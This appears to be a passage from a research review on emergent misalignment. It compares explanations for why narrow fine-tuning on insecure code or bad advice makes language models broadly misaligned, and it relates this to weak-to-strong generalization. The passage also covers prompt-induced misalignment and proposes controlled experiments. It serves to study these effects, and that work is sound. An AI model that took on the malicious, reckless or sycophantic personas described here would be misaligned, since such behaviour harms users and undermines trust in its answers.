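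Comparisons between studies can't settle whether restricting weight updates produces emergent misalignment, because researchers usually change other settings along with the rank. For example, Rao and colleagues used a scaling factor of 256 for a single rank-1 adapter, but a scaling factor of 64 and half the learning rate for rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

A tight restriction doesn't always cause misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank 32 for all 12 of their open models, and only two became misaligned consistently.

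#### When all the weights can change

The best evidence that restricting weight updates matters comes from full fine-tuning. When Qwen2.5-32B was fully fine-tuned on insecure code, its misalignment rate was only 0.3%, and it was close to zero in each of four runs. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data never raised it above 1.6% of coherent prose answers. In a run with saved checkpoints, it never exceeded 0.75% of all answers, so the model didn't become misaligned early and then recover.

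Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether a misaligned persona helps the model with its task, as Cundy's account requires. They moved the model's activations slightly along the persona direction and measured how fast the training loss changed. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was -0.52 along the persona direction and about zero along a random one, so moving towards the persona made the insecure code easier to predict. After full fine-tuning, the slope along the persona direction was about -0.004, so the persona barely helped with the task any more, presumably because the model had learned the narrow skill directly.

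This supports the idea that the persona is a shortcut, but the slope on secure code was -0.37, about 70% of the slope on insecure code. Most of the initial benefit was therefore unrelated to security holes.

If restriction matters, the number of directions in which the weights can change seems to matter, not the size of the change. When Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty to full fine-tuning for moving the weights far from their original values, misalignment stayed at about 1% or less. But the strongest penalty also reduced the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to zero, so that model hadn't learned the task and is a poor test of how a model would learn it under the penalty.

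Bad advice can cause emergent misalignment even when weight updates aren't restricted. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of about 22% in the same 32-billion-parameter model and about 24% in the 7-billion-parameter version. The rate was 13.9% for risky financial advice and 6.4% for reckless sports advice. The researchers then kept only the largest components of the weight changes from the medical training. Misalignment rose steadily with the number of components they kept, so in this case it depended on many directions.

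In other models, insecure code can also cause misalignment without the restriction, as Li and colleagues' full fine-tuning experiments showed.

The evidence from GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, training on insecure code lowered the average alignment score from 93 to 68 in GPT-4o and from 93 to 42 in GPT-4.1. The paper describes the service as full-weight fine-tuning, but *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list from the team that discovered the effect, calls the method "certainly some parameter-efficient finetuning", the category that includes LoRA. OpenAI's own experiments are more informative because, according to Drake and Eberstadt, the company's researchers used full fine-tuning throughout and found broad misalignment in GPT-4o after training it on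 insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt try to reconcile these results by proposing two routes to misalignment. If the training task is far from broad misalignment in the model's representation, the model adopts the persona as a shortcut under a low-rank update but learns the task separately under full fine-tuning. If the task is close, learning it makes the model broadly misaligned whatever the training method. On this account, insecure code would be far from broad misalignment for Qwen2.5-32B and close to it for GPT-4o.

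This is plausible, but nobody has measured the distance in GPT-4o. Even in Qwen, the researchers' geometric measure barely separated insecure code from medical advice. Without a better measure, calling a task "close" because full fine-tuning on it caused misalignment would be circular.

### Misalignment from a prompt alone

A model can also pick up a behaviour from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts containing eight pieces of risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, followed by a question, usually on another subject. Some prompts presented the advice as demonstrations, written as replies to earlier questions, and ended where the model's own reply would come next. Others presented the same advice as documents, for use as reference material.

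For financial advice, the demonstrations produced a misalignment rate 30 percentage points higher than the documents did, and for sports advice the gap was 31.6 points. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap appeared with all ten sets of examples the researchers tried for each subject. It was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime, so the model wasn't just giving more advice of the same kind.

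Misalignment rose only when the documents were harmful and the prompt treated their advice as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues explicitly told the model to follow the pattern and attitude of the financial documents, misalignment rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no such effect with safe documents of matching length.

The effect also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points for financial advice, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples. Most of them refused or became incoherent.

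Since these prompts don't change the weights, broad misalignment doesn't always require a restricted weight update. A defender of Cundy's hypothesis could reply that prompts are restricted too, because they can only bring out abilities the model already has. But if "restriction" covers both prompts and low-rank updates, the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from the salience explanation.

Misalignment from prompts may also have a different cause. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern, since a model asked to continue harmful behaviour will behave harmfully. The effect also depends on the type of example. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which prompts containing bad medical or security examples caused misalignment in 2% to 17% of answers, but prompts containing insecure code caused none. The prompt results are therefore a counterexample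 to the weight-update explanation for bad advice, but not for insecure code, which Cundy set out to explain.

Removing the restriction on weight updates by fully fine-tuning the model on insecure code prevented broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B but not in GPT-4o. The restriction can therefore determine whether a particular model becomes broadly misaligned, but it isn't a general requirement for emergent misalignment.

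### Leakage between overlapping features

Cundy's account requires malice to improve performance on the training task. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose that harmful features can become stronger even when they don't improve performance. Language models represent more features than their activations have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features can't all be perpendicular, so strengthening one also strengthens others that point in a similar direction.

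Let $d_{\text{code}}$ be the direction of an insecure-code feature and $d_j$ the direction of a harmful one. If fine-tuning moves the activations by $\alpha\,d_{\text{code}}$, the activity of the harmful feature changes by approximately

$$\Delta f_j\approx\alpha\,\langle d_j,d_{\text{code}}\rangle$$

For directions of length 1, the inner product is the cosine similarity. If it is 0.2, the harmful feature gains a fifth as much as the insecure-code feature.

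To test this, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features most associated with insecure code, secure code and toxic text in five open models. They then compared how closely the code features resembled the toxic ones. For secure code, the average similarity was between 0.04 and 0.08. For insecure code it was higher in every model:

| Model | Similarity of insecure-code and toxic features | Misaligned answers after training on insecure code |
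| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.209 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.139 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 |

Greater similarity went with more misalignment within the Gemma family, but not across families. Llama had the highest similarity but gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. The toxic features are also an imperfect proxy for malice, because in Gemma 2 2B they mainly promoted swear words and insults, and a misaligned answer can be polite.

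Minegishi and colleagues also mixed secure and insecure examples and removed the half closest to the toxic features. After training on the rest, Gemma 2 2B gave 57 misaligned answers, 34.5% fewer than the 87 it gave after training on the full mixture. It gave 84 when half the examples were removed at random, and 59 when a language model chose which examples to remove. The model trained on the filtered data predicted insecure code slightly better than the one trained after random removal, so the filter didn't work simply by preventing the model from learning such code.

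The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational, since they didn't change the similarity between features to see whether misalignment followed. They used LoRA for all their fine-tuning, but their derivation doesn't depend on rank. An update with more free directions could cancel the leakage, but doing so wouldn't lower the training loss if the harmful feature doesn't affect the code. Leakage could therefore explain misalignment after full fine-tuning, which Cundy's hypothesis can't, but leakage doesn't explain why full fine-tuning on insecure code left Qwen2.5-32B aligned.

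### Transfer through the chat template

The "Piggyback" paper of June 2026 proposes a different route to emergent misalignment, through the tokens of the chat template, which are the fixed markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's replies. These markers appear in every conversation. If training ties bad behaviour to them instead of to coding requests, the behaviour could appear in any conversation, even without a persona or a low-rank update.

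The chat markers do seem to matter in GPT-4o. The feature that OpenAI found had weakened most during fine-tuning is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. But misalignment can also spread without shared markers. Drake and Eberstadt trained their models on plain text without chat markers. A model trained on insecure code in this format gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time when the questions used the same format, and 2.1% of the time when they used the normal chat template. The shared format therefore seems to have strengthened the misalignment.

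*Conditional misalignment* found a similar effect of format in GPT-4o. After training on insecure code, the model was more misaligned when the researchers formatted ordinary questions as a web application template, which resembles some of the training data. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned when given the same format, so the format alone wasn't enough to cause misalignment.

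## Where the explanations predict different results

Each explanation can account for at least one of the two basic results, so those results alone aren't enough to choose between them. Their predictions differ more clearly when researchers change one part of an experiment and keep the rest the same.

The two tables below cover seven such changes. "Tested" means that researchers have made the change with reasonable controls, whether or not the prediction held. "Partly tested" means that the experiment had a confounder or covered only some cases. For weak-to-strong generalization, the outcome is the PGR:

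| Change | Salience | Overlap | Error structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More overlap examples | Little change if the concept is already salient (untested) | Rises (partly tested) | No change if mistakes stay as easy to copy (untested) |
| More salient concept | Rises (partly tested) | No change if the student can already use the hard pattern (untested) | No change if mistakes stay as easy to copy (untested) |
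| Mistakes that are easier to copy, same accuracy | No change (tested) | Falls if more mistakes land on overlap examples (untested) | Falls (tested) |
| Higher adapter rank | Little change (partly tested) | No clear prediction | Falls (partly tested) |
| Longer training | Rises, then falls (tested) | No clear prediction | Falls once the student learns the mistakes (tested) |
| Larger student | Rises (tested) | Rises if the student can use more hard patterns (untested) | Falls if the student copies mistakes more easily (partly tested) |
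| Prompt instead of training | Gain remains (partly tested) | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

For emergent misalignment, the outcome is the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Overlap and error type drop out, because there is no weak supervisor:

| Change | Salience | Underfitting | Restricted updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More salient concept | Rises (partly tested) | No change if prompts resemble the training data as before (untested) | Rises only when updates are restricted (untested) |
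| Higher adapter rank | Little change (partly tested) | Falls as the fit improves (partly tested) | Falls (partly tested) |
| Longer training | Appears before the narrow skill (tested) | Falls once the fit is close (partly tested) | Falls only if the update can express the narrow skill alone (partly tested) |
| Larger model | Rises (partly tested) | Falls as the fit improves (partly tested) | No clear prediction |
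| Prompt instead of training | Remains (partly tested) | No clear prediction | Disappears (partly tested) |

### Changing the data, the concept or the mistakes

If salience is the explanation, a few clear examples should be enough for a concept that is already easy to bring out, and more overlap should soon stop helping. On the overlap account, more overlap should keep helping for longer. Shin and colleagues found that accuracy rose with overlap, but the labels probably became more accurate too. A better test would use two concepts that differ in how easily a probe can read them. On the salience account, the student should need fewer overlap examples for the more readable one.

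Making a concept more salient without changing the fine-tuning data should increase both PGR and the spread of misalignment. Extra training on unlabelled text raised PGR on reward modelling, but nobody checked whether it also raised salience. In Askin and colleagues' artificial language, more exposure to the misaligned answer during pretraining made that answer spread more later for a hard task but not for an easy one.

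Askin and colleagues also compared six tasks by how accurately the aligned model performed them before any bad fine-tuning. Misalignment spread further across domains on tasks the model had learned well. The trend was weaker but remained after they controlled for how misaligned the model had become on each task in the training domain. This fits the salience explanation if accuracy is a fair measure of salience, but the six tasks also differed in structure.

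Salience should matter in fewer cases under the rival explanations. If the cause is underfitting, salience matters only if it changes which prompts resemble the training data. If the cause is restricted updates, it should matter only when the model can't easily learn the narrow skill directly.

Changing which labels are wrong gives the clearest result in either table. PGR varied widely between sets of labels with the same accuracy, which error structure predicts and salience alone does not. The overlap account predicts that the result depends on where the mistakes fall. In the earlier example of 300 overlap reviews, 30 wrong labels left a surplus of 240 in favour of the hard pattern. With 90 wrong labels the surplus would be 120, even if the supervisor made 60 fewer mistakes elsewhere and its overall accuracy stayed the same. No experiment has moved mistakes between the groups in this way.

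### Changing the rank or using a prompt

A student with a higher-rank adapter can copy more of its supervisor's mistakes, so the error-structure explanation predicts a lower PGR at higher ranks. In preliminary experiments by Burns and colleagues, LoRA did not beat plain fine-tuning at any rank they tested. For emergent misalignment, the evidence on rank differs between training on insecure code and training on bad advice, and newer experiments show why the advice results are hard to attribute to rank.

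Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject. They varied the rank, learning rate, weight decay, amount of data and length of training. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a single line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

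Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the bad behaviour on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate on the other subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how much the bad behaviour increases on the other subject as the model learns the narrow behaviour more strongly.

If a low rank made bad behaviour spread more, low-rank adapters should have had a different line from full fine-tuning, but in Qwen2.5-14B the slopes for unsafe advice differed by at most 0.13. Rank mainly changed how well the model learned the bad advice, and the spread followed from that. This counts against the restricted-update explanation for advice but not for insecure code, which the experiments didn't include. Misalignment rates at different ranks are therefore hard to compare unless the models have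 learned the narrow behaviour equally well.

The choice of layers mattered more than the rank. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers of Qwen2.5-14B, the slope was lower than when they updated the whole model. This was true for all ten pairs of subjects, with a median difference of 0.28. Updating only the first three layers sometimes gave a higher slope than updating the whole model. In OLMo-3-7B, for instance, the slope from medical advice to sports advice was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three.

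Restricting an update to certain layers can make misalignment spread more or less, depending on the layers. The slope fell fairly steadily from early layers to late ones, which none of the explanations predicted. A simple salience account might predict the most spread from the middle layers, where steering produced the most unsafe answers. Sycophancy was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject, and the choice of layers made little difference to it.

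Prompting doesn't update a model's weights, so the restricted-update explanation predicts no broad misalignment, while the salience explanation predicts that both weak-to-strong generalization and broad misalignment can still occur. Both have occurred in some models, in the few-shot results with weak labels and the bad-advice prompts for Gemini. But Li and colleagues found that an instruction to be evil produced an average harm score of 50 out of 100, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code. The fine-tuned models were consistently less harmful on prompts further from the training data, while the prompted models were not. If both methods bring out the same concept, the salience explanation has to account for why fine-tuning does so unevenly.

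### Why longer training seems to work in opposite directions

When a student is much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rises early and then falls as it learns the supervisor's mistakes. It seems to learn the correct concept before the literal labels. The order looks reversed in models fine-tuned on insecure code. By the last checkpoint before broad misalignment appeared, the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments had made an average of 93% of their progress on the narrow skill. If fine-tuning brings out a salient concept more readily than the literal target, broad misalignment should have appeared first.

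Part of the conflict comes from wrongly equating insecure code with the weak supervisor's mistakes. The two differ because the mistakes contradict the correct concept, while insecure code is consistent with malice. Copying the mistakes corresponds instead to learning to write insecure code while staying aligned everywhere else.

The shared explanation still needs to say why malice takes so long to show outside code. One way is to separate the strength of the concept from its visibility on a particular prompt. Let the score for an answer that expresses the concept, on prompt $x$ after $t$ training steps, be

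$$z_x(t)=b_x+r_x\,c(t)-m_x\,e(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the strength of the concept, and $r_x$ is how strongly the prompt engages it. The starting score, $b_x$, is very low for a harmful answer from an aligned model. The last term covers training examples that contradict the concept. In that term, $e(t)$ is how well the model has learned the pattern of those exceptions, and $m_x$ is how far the pattern applies to the prompt.

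With weak labels, $c(t)$ rises first and $e(t)$ catches up later, so accuracy rises and then falls. A weaker supervisor makes more mistakes, which would help explain why accuracy falls when the gap between supervisor and student is large. The insecure-code training data contains no examples that contradict malice, so the last term disappears. Malice then grows throughout training, but it appears in answers to coding requests long before it appears in answers to questions about boredom.

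This addition also gives a reason for the line that Mukherjee and colleagues found. If the scores on two subjects both depend on the same $c(t)$, plotting one score against the other gives a straight line, and longer training only moves the model along it. The line can look like a delay. Here are two hypothetical lines with a slope of 0.8, one for a subject close to the training data ($\alpha=-0.5$) and one for a distant subject ($\alpha=-3$):

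| Rate on the training subject | Rate on a close subject | Rate on a distant subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 70% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 91% | 13% |

On the distant subject, bad behaviour is barely detectable until the model has nearly mastered the narrow task. It would therefore seem to emerge afterwards, even though both rates rose together. Nobody has fitted such a line to insecure code, so this is only a possible explanation for the 93%.

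#### Whether medical advice helps

Misalignment appeared earlier in training with bad medical advice than with insecure code. The extended explanation would predict this if questions about harm engage the concept more strongly after medical training. With medical advice, the last checkpoints without significant misalignment came at 38.6% of training on average. The same training also made some models less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but this happened later, with their last unaffected checkpoints at 88.1%. The order therefore depends on the test as well as the training data, so the medical result does not require a separate mechanism.

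Schreiber and Goldstein call the late pattern "Solve-Then-Generalize" and the early one "Generalize-First". Of the 13 runs that showed a significant loss of truthfulness after training on code, only two followed the early pattern. In one of them, a Llama 70B model began to lose truthfulness before it had made any measurable progress on insecure code, which is the order the unmodified salience explanation predicts.

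The medical results support the underfitting explanation equally well, because it also predicts that answers will change sooner on questions closer to the training data. It also produces a straight line between subjects, with resemblance to the training data in place of $r_x$. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could choose prompts that resemble the training data equally but engage a persona direction to different degrees in the original model. The salience explanation predicts earlier misalignment on the prompts that engage the direction more, while resemblance alone predicts no difference.

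The extended explanation would be wrong if the persona direction stayed unchanged on unrelated prompts until the model had almost finished learning the narrow skill. It also predicts that emergent misalignment can be made to follow the weak-to-strong order. If 30% of the training replies contained secure code, always in answer to requests about files, the model should first write insecure code for every request and only later learn to write secure code for requests about files.

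The explanations make different predictions for very long training. The underfitting explanation predicts that misalignment will narrow once the model fits the training data closely enough, but no emergent misalignment experiment has come near that fit. In a different setting, Mehri and Schütze trained for 20 passes, until every model gave the right answer for all its training items, and readable relations still generalized well. A perfect score on the training items therefore doesn't always confine what a model learns to those items, although in that experiment the broader rule never conflicted with the labels. Under the restricted-update explanation, more training narrows misalignment only if the update can express the narrow skill by itself. The fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, which stayed aligned at every saved checkpoint, fits that explanation.

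### Why larger students recover less of the gap on chess

Larger models should represent more concepts and represent them better. If the shared explanation is right, both effects should therefore grow with model size. Misalignment did grow with size in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, whether the models were trained on code or on medical advice. In the models trained on medical advice, the loss of truthfulness also correlated with size, with a coefficient of 0.72.

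Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters, but this may be because larger models learn the narrow behaviour better. The models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested fell near the same line despite their different sizes, which suggests that size did little to change the spread at a given level of narrow learning. There were exceptions, such as one pair of subjects on which OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 and the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The largest model they tested also had only 14 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison would be more informative if it matched large and small models on how strongly the models had learned the narrow behaviour.

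For weak-to-strong generalization, PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell on chess. PGR can fall even if the student doesn't get worse, because a larger student can have a higher ceiling. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles and the student solves 30%. If the student's ceiling is 40%, the PGR is 50%. If a larger student also solves 30% but has a ceiling of 70%, the PGR is only 20%. Something like this happened with the smallest supervisors. Larger students trained on their labels did barely better than smaller ones, even though the larger students were capable of better chess.

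Burns and colleagues also trained chess students in stages, a method called bootstrapping. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. The final student had the same prior knowledge of chess with or without bootstrapping, so salience alone can't explain the difference. The intermediate models probably supplied more accurate labels, or mistakes that were harder to copy, but the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

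Bootstrapping brought only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling, where PGR hadn't fallen with student size in the first place.

Another chess experiment used correct labels but trained models only on easy puzzles, as rated by human players. The models improved on the full test set, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. So even correct labels on easy puzzles didn't bring out a general ability to find the best move.

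The shared explanation could still hold if the training brought out the wrong concept. A model that has learned from many chess games may represent different standards of play. A weak supervisor's moves would then suggest a weak player, just as bad medical advice suggests a reckless adviser. Larger models might represent the weak player more clearly and imitate it better, which would explain why PGR falls on chess while misalignment grows.

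The explanation now allows PGR to move in either direction, so researchers would have to measure how salient both concepts are before training to make a prediction. PGR should rise with model size where the correct concept gains more salience than imitation does, and fall where it gains less. Nobody has made these measurements for chess.

### One ranking for both results

If the shared explanation is right, ranking many concepts by their salience in one model before fine-tuning should predict both PGR and the breadth of misalignment. Among the rival explanations, overlap or error structure might predict the PGR ranking, and resemblance to the training data might predict the breadth ranking, but none gives a reason for the two rankings to match.

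Researchers would have to test each concept in both halves of the experiment. For recklessness, the weak-to-strong half would have a supervisor label replies as reckless or careful, and researchers would calculate the student's PGR. In the misalignment half, they would fine-tune the same original model on reckless replies about one subject and measure recklessness on others. They would repeat this for sycophancy, dishonesty, sarcasm and other traits.

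Both outcomes need controls. The weak labels should have the same accuracy and similar kinds of mistakes for every trait. Breadth should be compared at the same level of narrow learning, which the between-subjects line makes possible. When the narrow rate is 50%, its z-score is zero, so the predicted rate elsewhere depends only on the intercept $\alpha$.

In existing results for one pair of traits, sycophancy spread to new subjects almost completely, while unsafe advice spread less. If salience explains the difference, sycophancy should be easier to read from the original models, and students should recover more of the gap when they learn it from weak labels. Two traits are too few for a ranking, but this first check would take little work.

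No published study appears to have tested one salience measure against both PGR and misalignment. Mehri and Schütze used the closest method, although they measured neither outcome. They ranked 70 relations by linear readability before fine-tuning and compared the ranking with later generalization. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training items and the items' frequency in pretraining text. When a model got a held-out item wrong, its answer was among the probe's top three 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the mistakes among items.

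*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) used a measure closer to promptability. The model had to give the identifier for a term from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Before fine-tuning, the researchers sampled the model's answers with a lot of randomness to see whether it ever produced the right identifier. After fine-tuning on other terms, the model got only 5.8% of the unseen terms right, and it had sometimes produced the right identifier for nearly all of those terms before fine-tuning.

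Both studies suggest that a measurement taken before training can predict what a model will generalize. But they use different measurements, so testing the shared explanation would require choosing one in advance and using it for both outcomes.

### An experiment that crosses the proposed causes

A matching ranking could still have another cause, such as the amount of pretraining text about each trait. To identify the cause, researchers would have to control how models learn the traits. They could do this with small models and an artificial language, as Askin and colleagues did. Those networks needed 15,000 steps of pretraining and only eight steps of misaligned fine-tuning, so researchers could repeat the process many times.

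Researchers would invent several traits for fictional writers and plant them in the pretraining text. Each trait would affect a writer's answers on every subject and would appear in 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text. Researchers would rotate the traits between frequencies across models, so that one unusually easy-to-learn trait couldn't be mistaken for an effect of frequency. Before fine-tuning, they would train a probe on some subjects and test it on others to measure whether higher frequency had made the trait more salient.

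Each pretrained model would then go through two kinds of fine-tuning:

- **Weak labels.** The student learns to recognize the trait from labels with a fixed accuracy. Overlap is low or high, and the mistakes are either random or follow a learnable rule.
- **Narrow examples.** The model learns to show the trait on one subject, and researchers measure how far it spreads to others. A fixed share of the examples contradicts the trait, either at random or according to a learnable rule.

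Both kinds of fine-tuning would use rank-1 adapters, rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning. That makes 48 combinations for weak labels and 24 for narrow examples, or 72 for each trait before any repeats. The explanations expect different patterns:

| Explanation | Recognizing the trait from weak labels | Spread from narrow examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salience | PGR rises with salience at every overlap, error type and rank | Spread rises with the same salience measure |
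| Overlap | PGR rises with overlap, and frequency matters only if it makes the hard pattern usable | No prediction |
| Error structure | PGR is higher with random mistakes at every frequency | No prediction |
| Underfitting | No prediction | Spread follows resemblance and closeness of fit, whatever the frequency |
| Restricted updates | No prediction | Spread is greatest at low rank, and frequency matters little under full fine-tuning |

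In the 0% condition, the invented trait is absent from pretraining. If salience is necessary, a student shouldn't beat weak labels with random errors for that trait, and narrow examples of it shouldn't spread. Error structure predicts that the student will still beat the labels if it has enough examples. If the student did beat them but the trait didn't spread, that would suggest that the two results have different causes. Researchers would have to check that the trait isn't a new combination of things the model already knows, because then its salience wouldn't be zero.

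Some results would favour combining the explanations. If frequency raised PGR only when the mistakes followed a learnable rule, salience would seem to work by keeping the student from copying them. If frequency increased spread only at rank 1, the model would seem to use a salient trait as a shortcut when it can't learn the narrow behaviour directly.

The experiment would also have to report raw accuracy alongside PGR, because a trait that is more frequent in pretraining may raise the strong ceiling as well as the student's accuracy. The frequencies would need to be far below 32.5%, the lowest share that Askin and colleagues used. They consider a full version with large language models too expensive. A cheaper option would be to continue pretraining an existing open model on text about invented characters, although the model would already have been trained on text about many similar ones.

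## Whether the shared explanation predicts or only fits

Nobody has tested the ranking prediction, so the case for the shared explanation rests mostly on results known before it was proposed. Philosophers of science disagree about how much such results should count. They say a theory accommodates a result that was used to build it, and predicts one that wasn't. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a nineteenth-century dispute about this difference. William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

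### When fitting known results is a problem

One of the encyclopedia's examples, from the philosopher Patrick Maher, shows why prediction seems to matter. An observer watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. A forecaster writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The forecaster's claim about the last toss is more believable. The observer only copied the first 99 results, but the probability of guessing them all by luck is $(1/2)^{99}$, so the forecaster almost certainly has a reliable method.

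Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the accidents in the data as well as the real pattern. Their analysis uses the Akaike information criterion, a standard estimate of how well a model will predict new data:

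$$\log \Pr(\text{data}\mid L(M))-k$$

Here $L(M)$ is the best-fitting version of the model $M$, and $k$ is its number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a model with 2 parameters has a log-likelihood of -50, and a model with 10 parameters has one of -45. Their scores are -52 and -55, so the simpler model should do better on new data even though it fits the old data less well.

In Hitchcock and Sober's main example, Annie builds a theory from all the data, while Penny builds hers from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Penny's success is evidence that her theory doesn't overfit, but it matters only if nobody can score the two theories directly. The salience explanation is stated mainly in words, and nobody can count its adjustable parts, so whether it predicted results or was fitted to them afterward is useful indirect evidence about overfitting.

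Accommodation is sometimes harmless. A teacher who calculates a class's average test score builds the average from the scores, so it has to fit them. It is still certainly right, since a wrong average wouldn't fit. Similarly, someone who draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and gets 300 black ones can reasonably conclude that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. In both cases, the data determine one number within a framework that nobody doubts.

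The danger grows when researchers search many possibilities and report the ones that fit. The encyclopedia describes a study that compared so many infant experiences, such as weaning, with later traits, such as nail biting, that some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Searching a sparse autoencoder for features that rise during bad fine-tuning carries the same risk, which is why steering with random features is an important control. As a similar precaution, Burns and colleagues set aside their largest model and about half of their language tasks while they developed their training methods. This protects their results from overfitting, but it doesn't protect their explanation of those results.

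### Four tests

An explanation has made a real forecast to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. The claim came before the result.
2. Researchers can measure its key quantity without looking at the result.
3. Rival explanations led people to expect something else.
4. A different result would have counted against it.

A claim can gain support from an older result if it implies that result without adjustment. Astronomers knew about the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit before Einstein accounted for it, but the drift still counted in favour of general relativity, because Einstein hadn't used it to build the theory and Newtonian mechanics gave no straightforward reason to expect it.

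### Whether anyone foresaw emergent misalignment

Burns and colleagues published the salience idea in December 2023, 14 months before Betley and colleagues announced emergent misalignment in February 2025. There is no sign that anyone derived the effect from the idea in that time. Betley and colleagues write in the supplement to their *Nature* paper that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had predicted this type of behaviour. Evans says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that implied it.

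Before publishing, the team also surveyed experts, asking them to predict the outcome without telling them it was surprising. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the responses showed the effect was highly unexpected. Evans describes the survey as small, so it can't show how rare correct predictions were among experts. It also doesn't show that the salience idea had no bearing on the outcome, since the respondents may not have thought to apply it. It does show that common assumptions about fine-tuning led people to expect something else. But a surprising result supports a theory only if the theory gave some reason to expect it.

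The salience idea, as it stood in 2023, predicted very little about emergent misalignment. It held that a weak supervisor elicits what the strong model already knows about the task. For insecure code, this implies that the model will become good at writing insecure code, perhaps better than its training examples, but implies nothing about what it will suggest to a bored user. To predict emergent misalignment, one has to add that training brings out malice and not just skill at writing insecure code, and that the malice attaches to the assistant in every conversation. Researchers added both assumptions after seeing the misaligned answers.

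A general expectation that fine-tuning will have strange effects isn't enough either, because it would have fitted just as well if training on insecure code had made the model religious.

In the discussion under the Betley and colleagues announcement, a commenter, Martin Randall, was surprised by the paper but thought its result obvious in retrospect. Randall argued that models learn the idea of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant from text that such assistants have written. Randall predicted that the effect would not occur in base models that had seen no data from after 2020. Randall also predicted that it would be stronger in models that had seen more text from such assistants, and in models trained to behave like them.

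These come closest to a dated forecast of emergent misalignment based on salience, because they tie the effect to how much a model has learned about a particular concept. Betley and colleagues have since found the effect in models without preference training. That counts against a stronger suggestion in the same discussion, that fine-tuning simply reverses a model's safety training. The finding doesn't test Randall's forecast about base models, since recent base models were trained on plenty of text from after 2020.

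*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a more relevant experiment. Researchers pretrained four models on different selections of text about AI. Before any bad fine-tuning, some of the models were much less misaligned than others, but all four became emergently misaligned on each of three narrow datasets. If text about badly behaved AI is what makes the concept salient, the models that had seen little of it should have been harder to misalign. They may have been, but not by enough to keep them aligned. However, the researchers didn't measure salience separately, and stories about human villains could have kept the concept available.

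### The record of each explanation

The other explanations have made more specific claims. In the table below, the dates are those of the claim and of the result that tested it:

| Claim | Came before the result | Measurable separately | Rivals expected otherwise | Could have failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salience: students improve as the task becomes more readable | Yes (2023, 2026) | Yes | Partly | Yes |
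| Salience: insecure code causes broad misalignment | No | Not at the time | Yes (survey) | No |
| Overlap: accuracy rises with overlap | Same paper (2024) | Partly | No | Yes |
| Error structure: students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves | Yes (2023, 2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Underfitting: misalignment fades on less similar prompts | Partly (2025, 2026) | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Restricted updates: misalignment peaks at middle ranks | Same post (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

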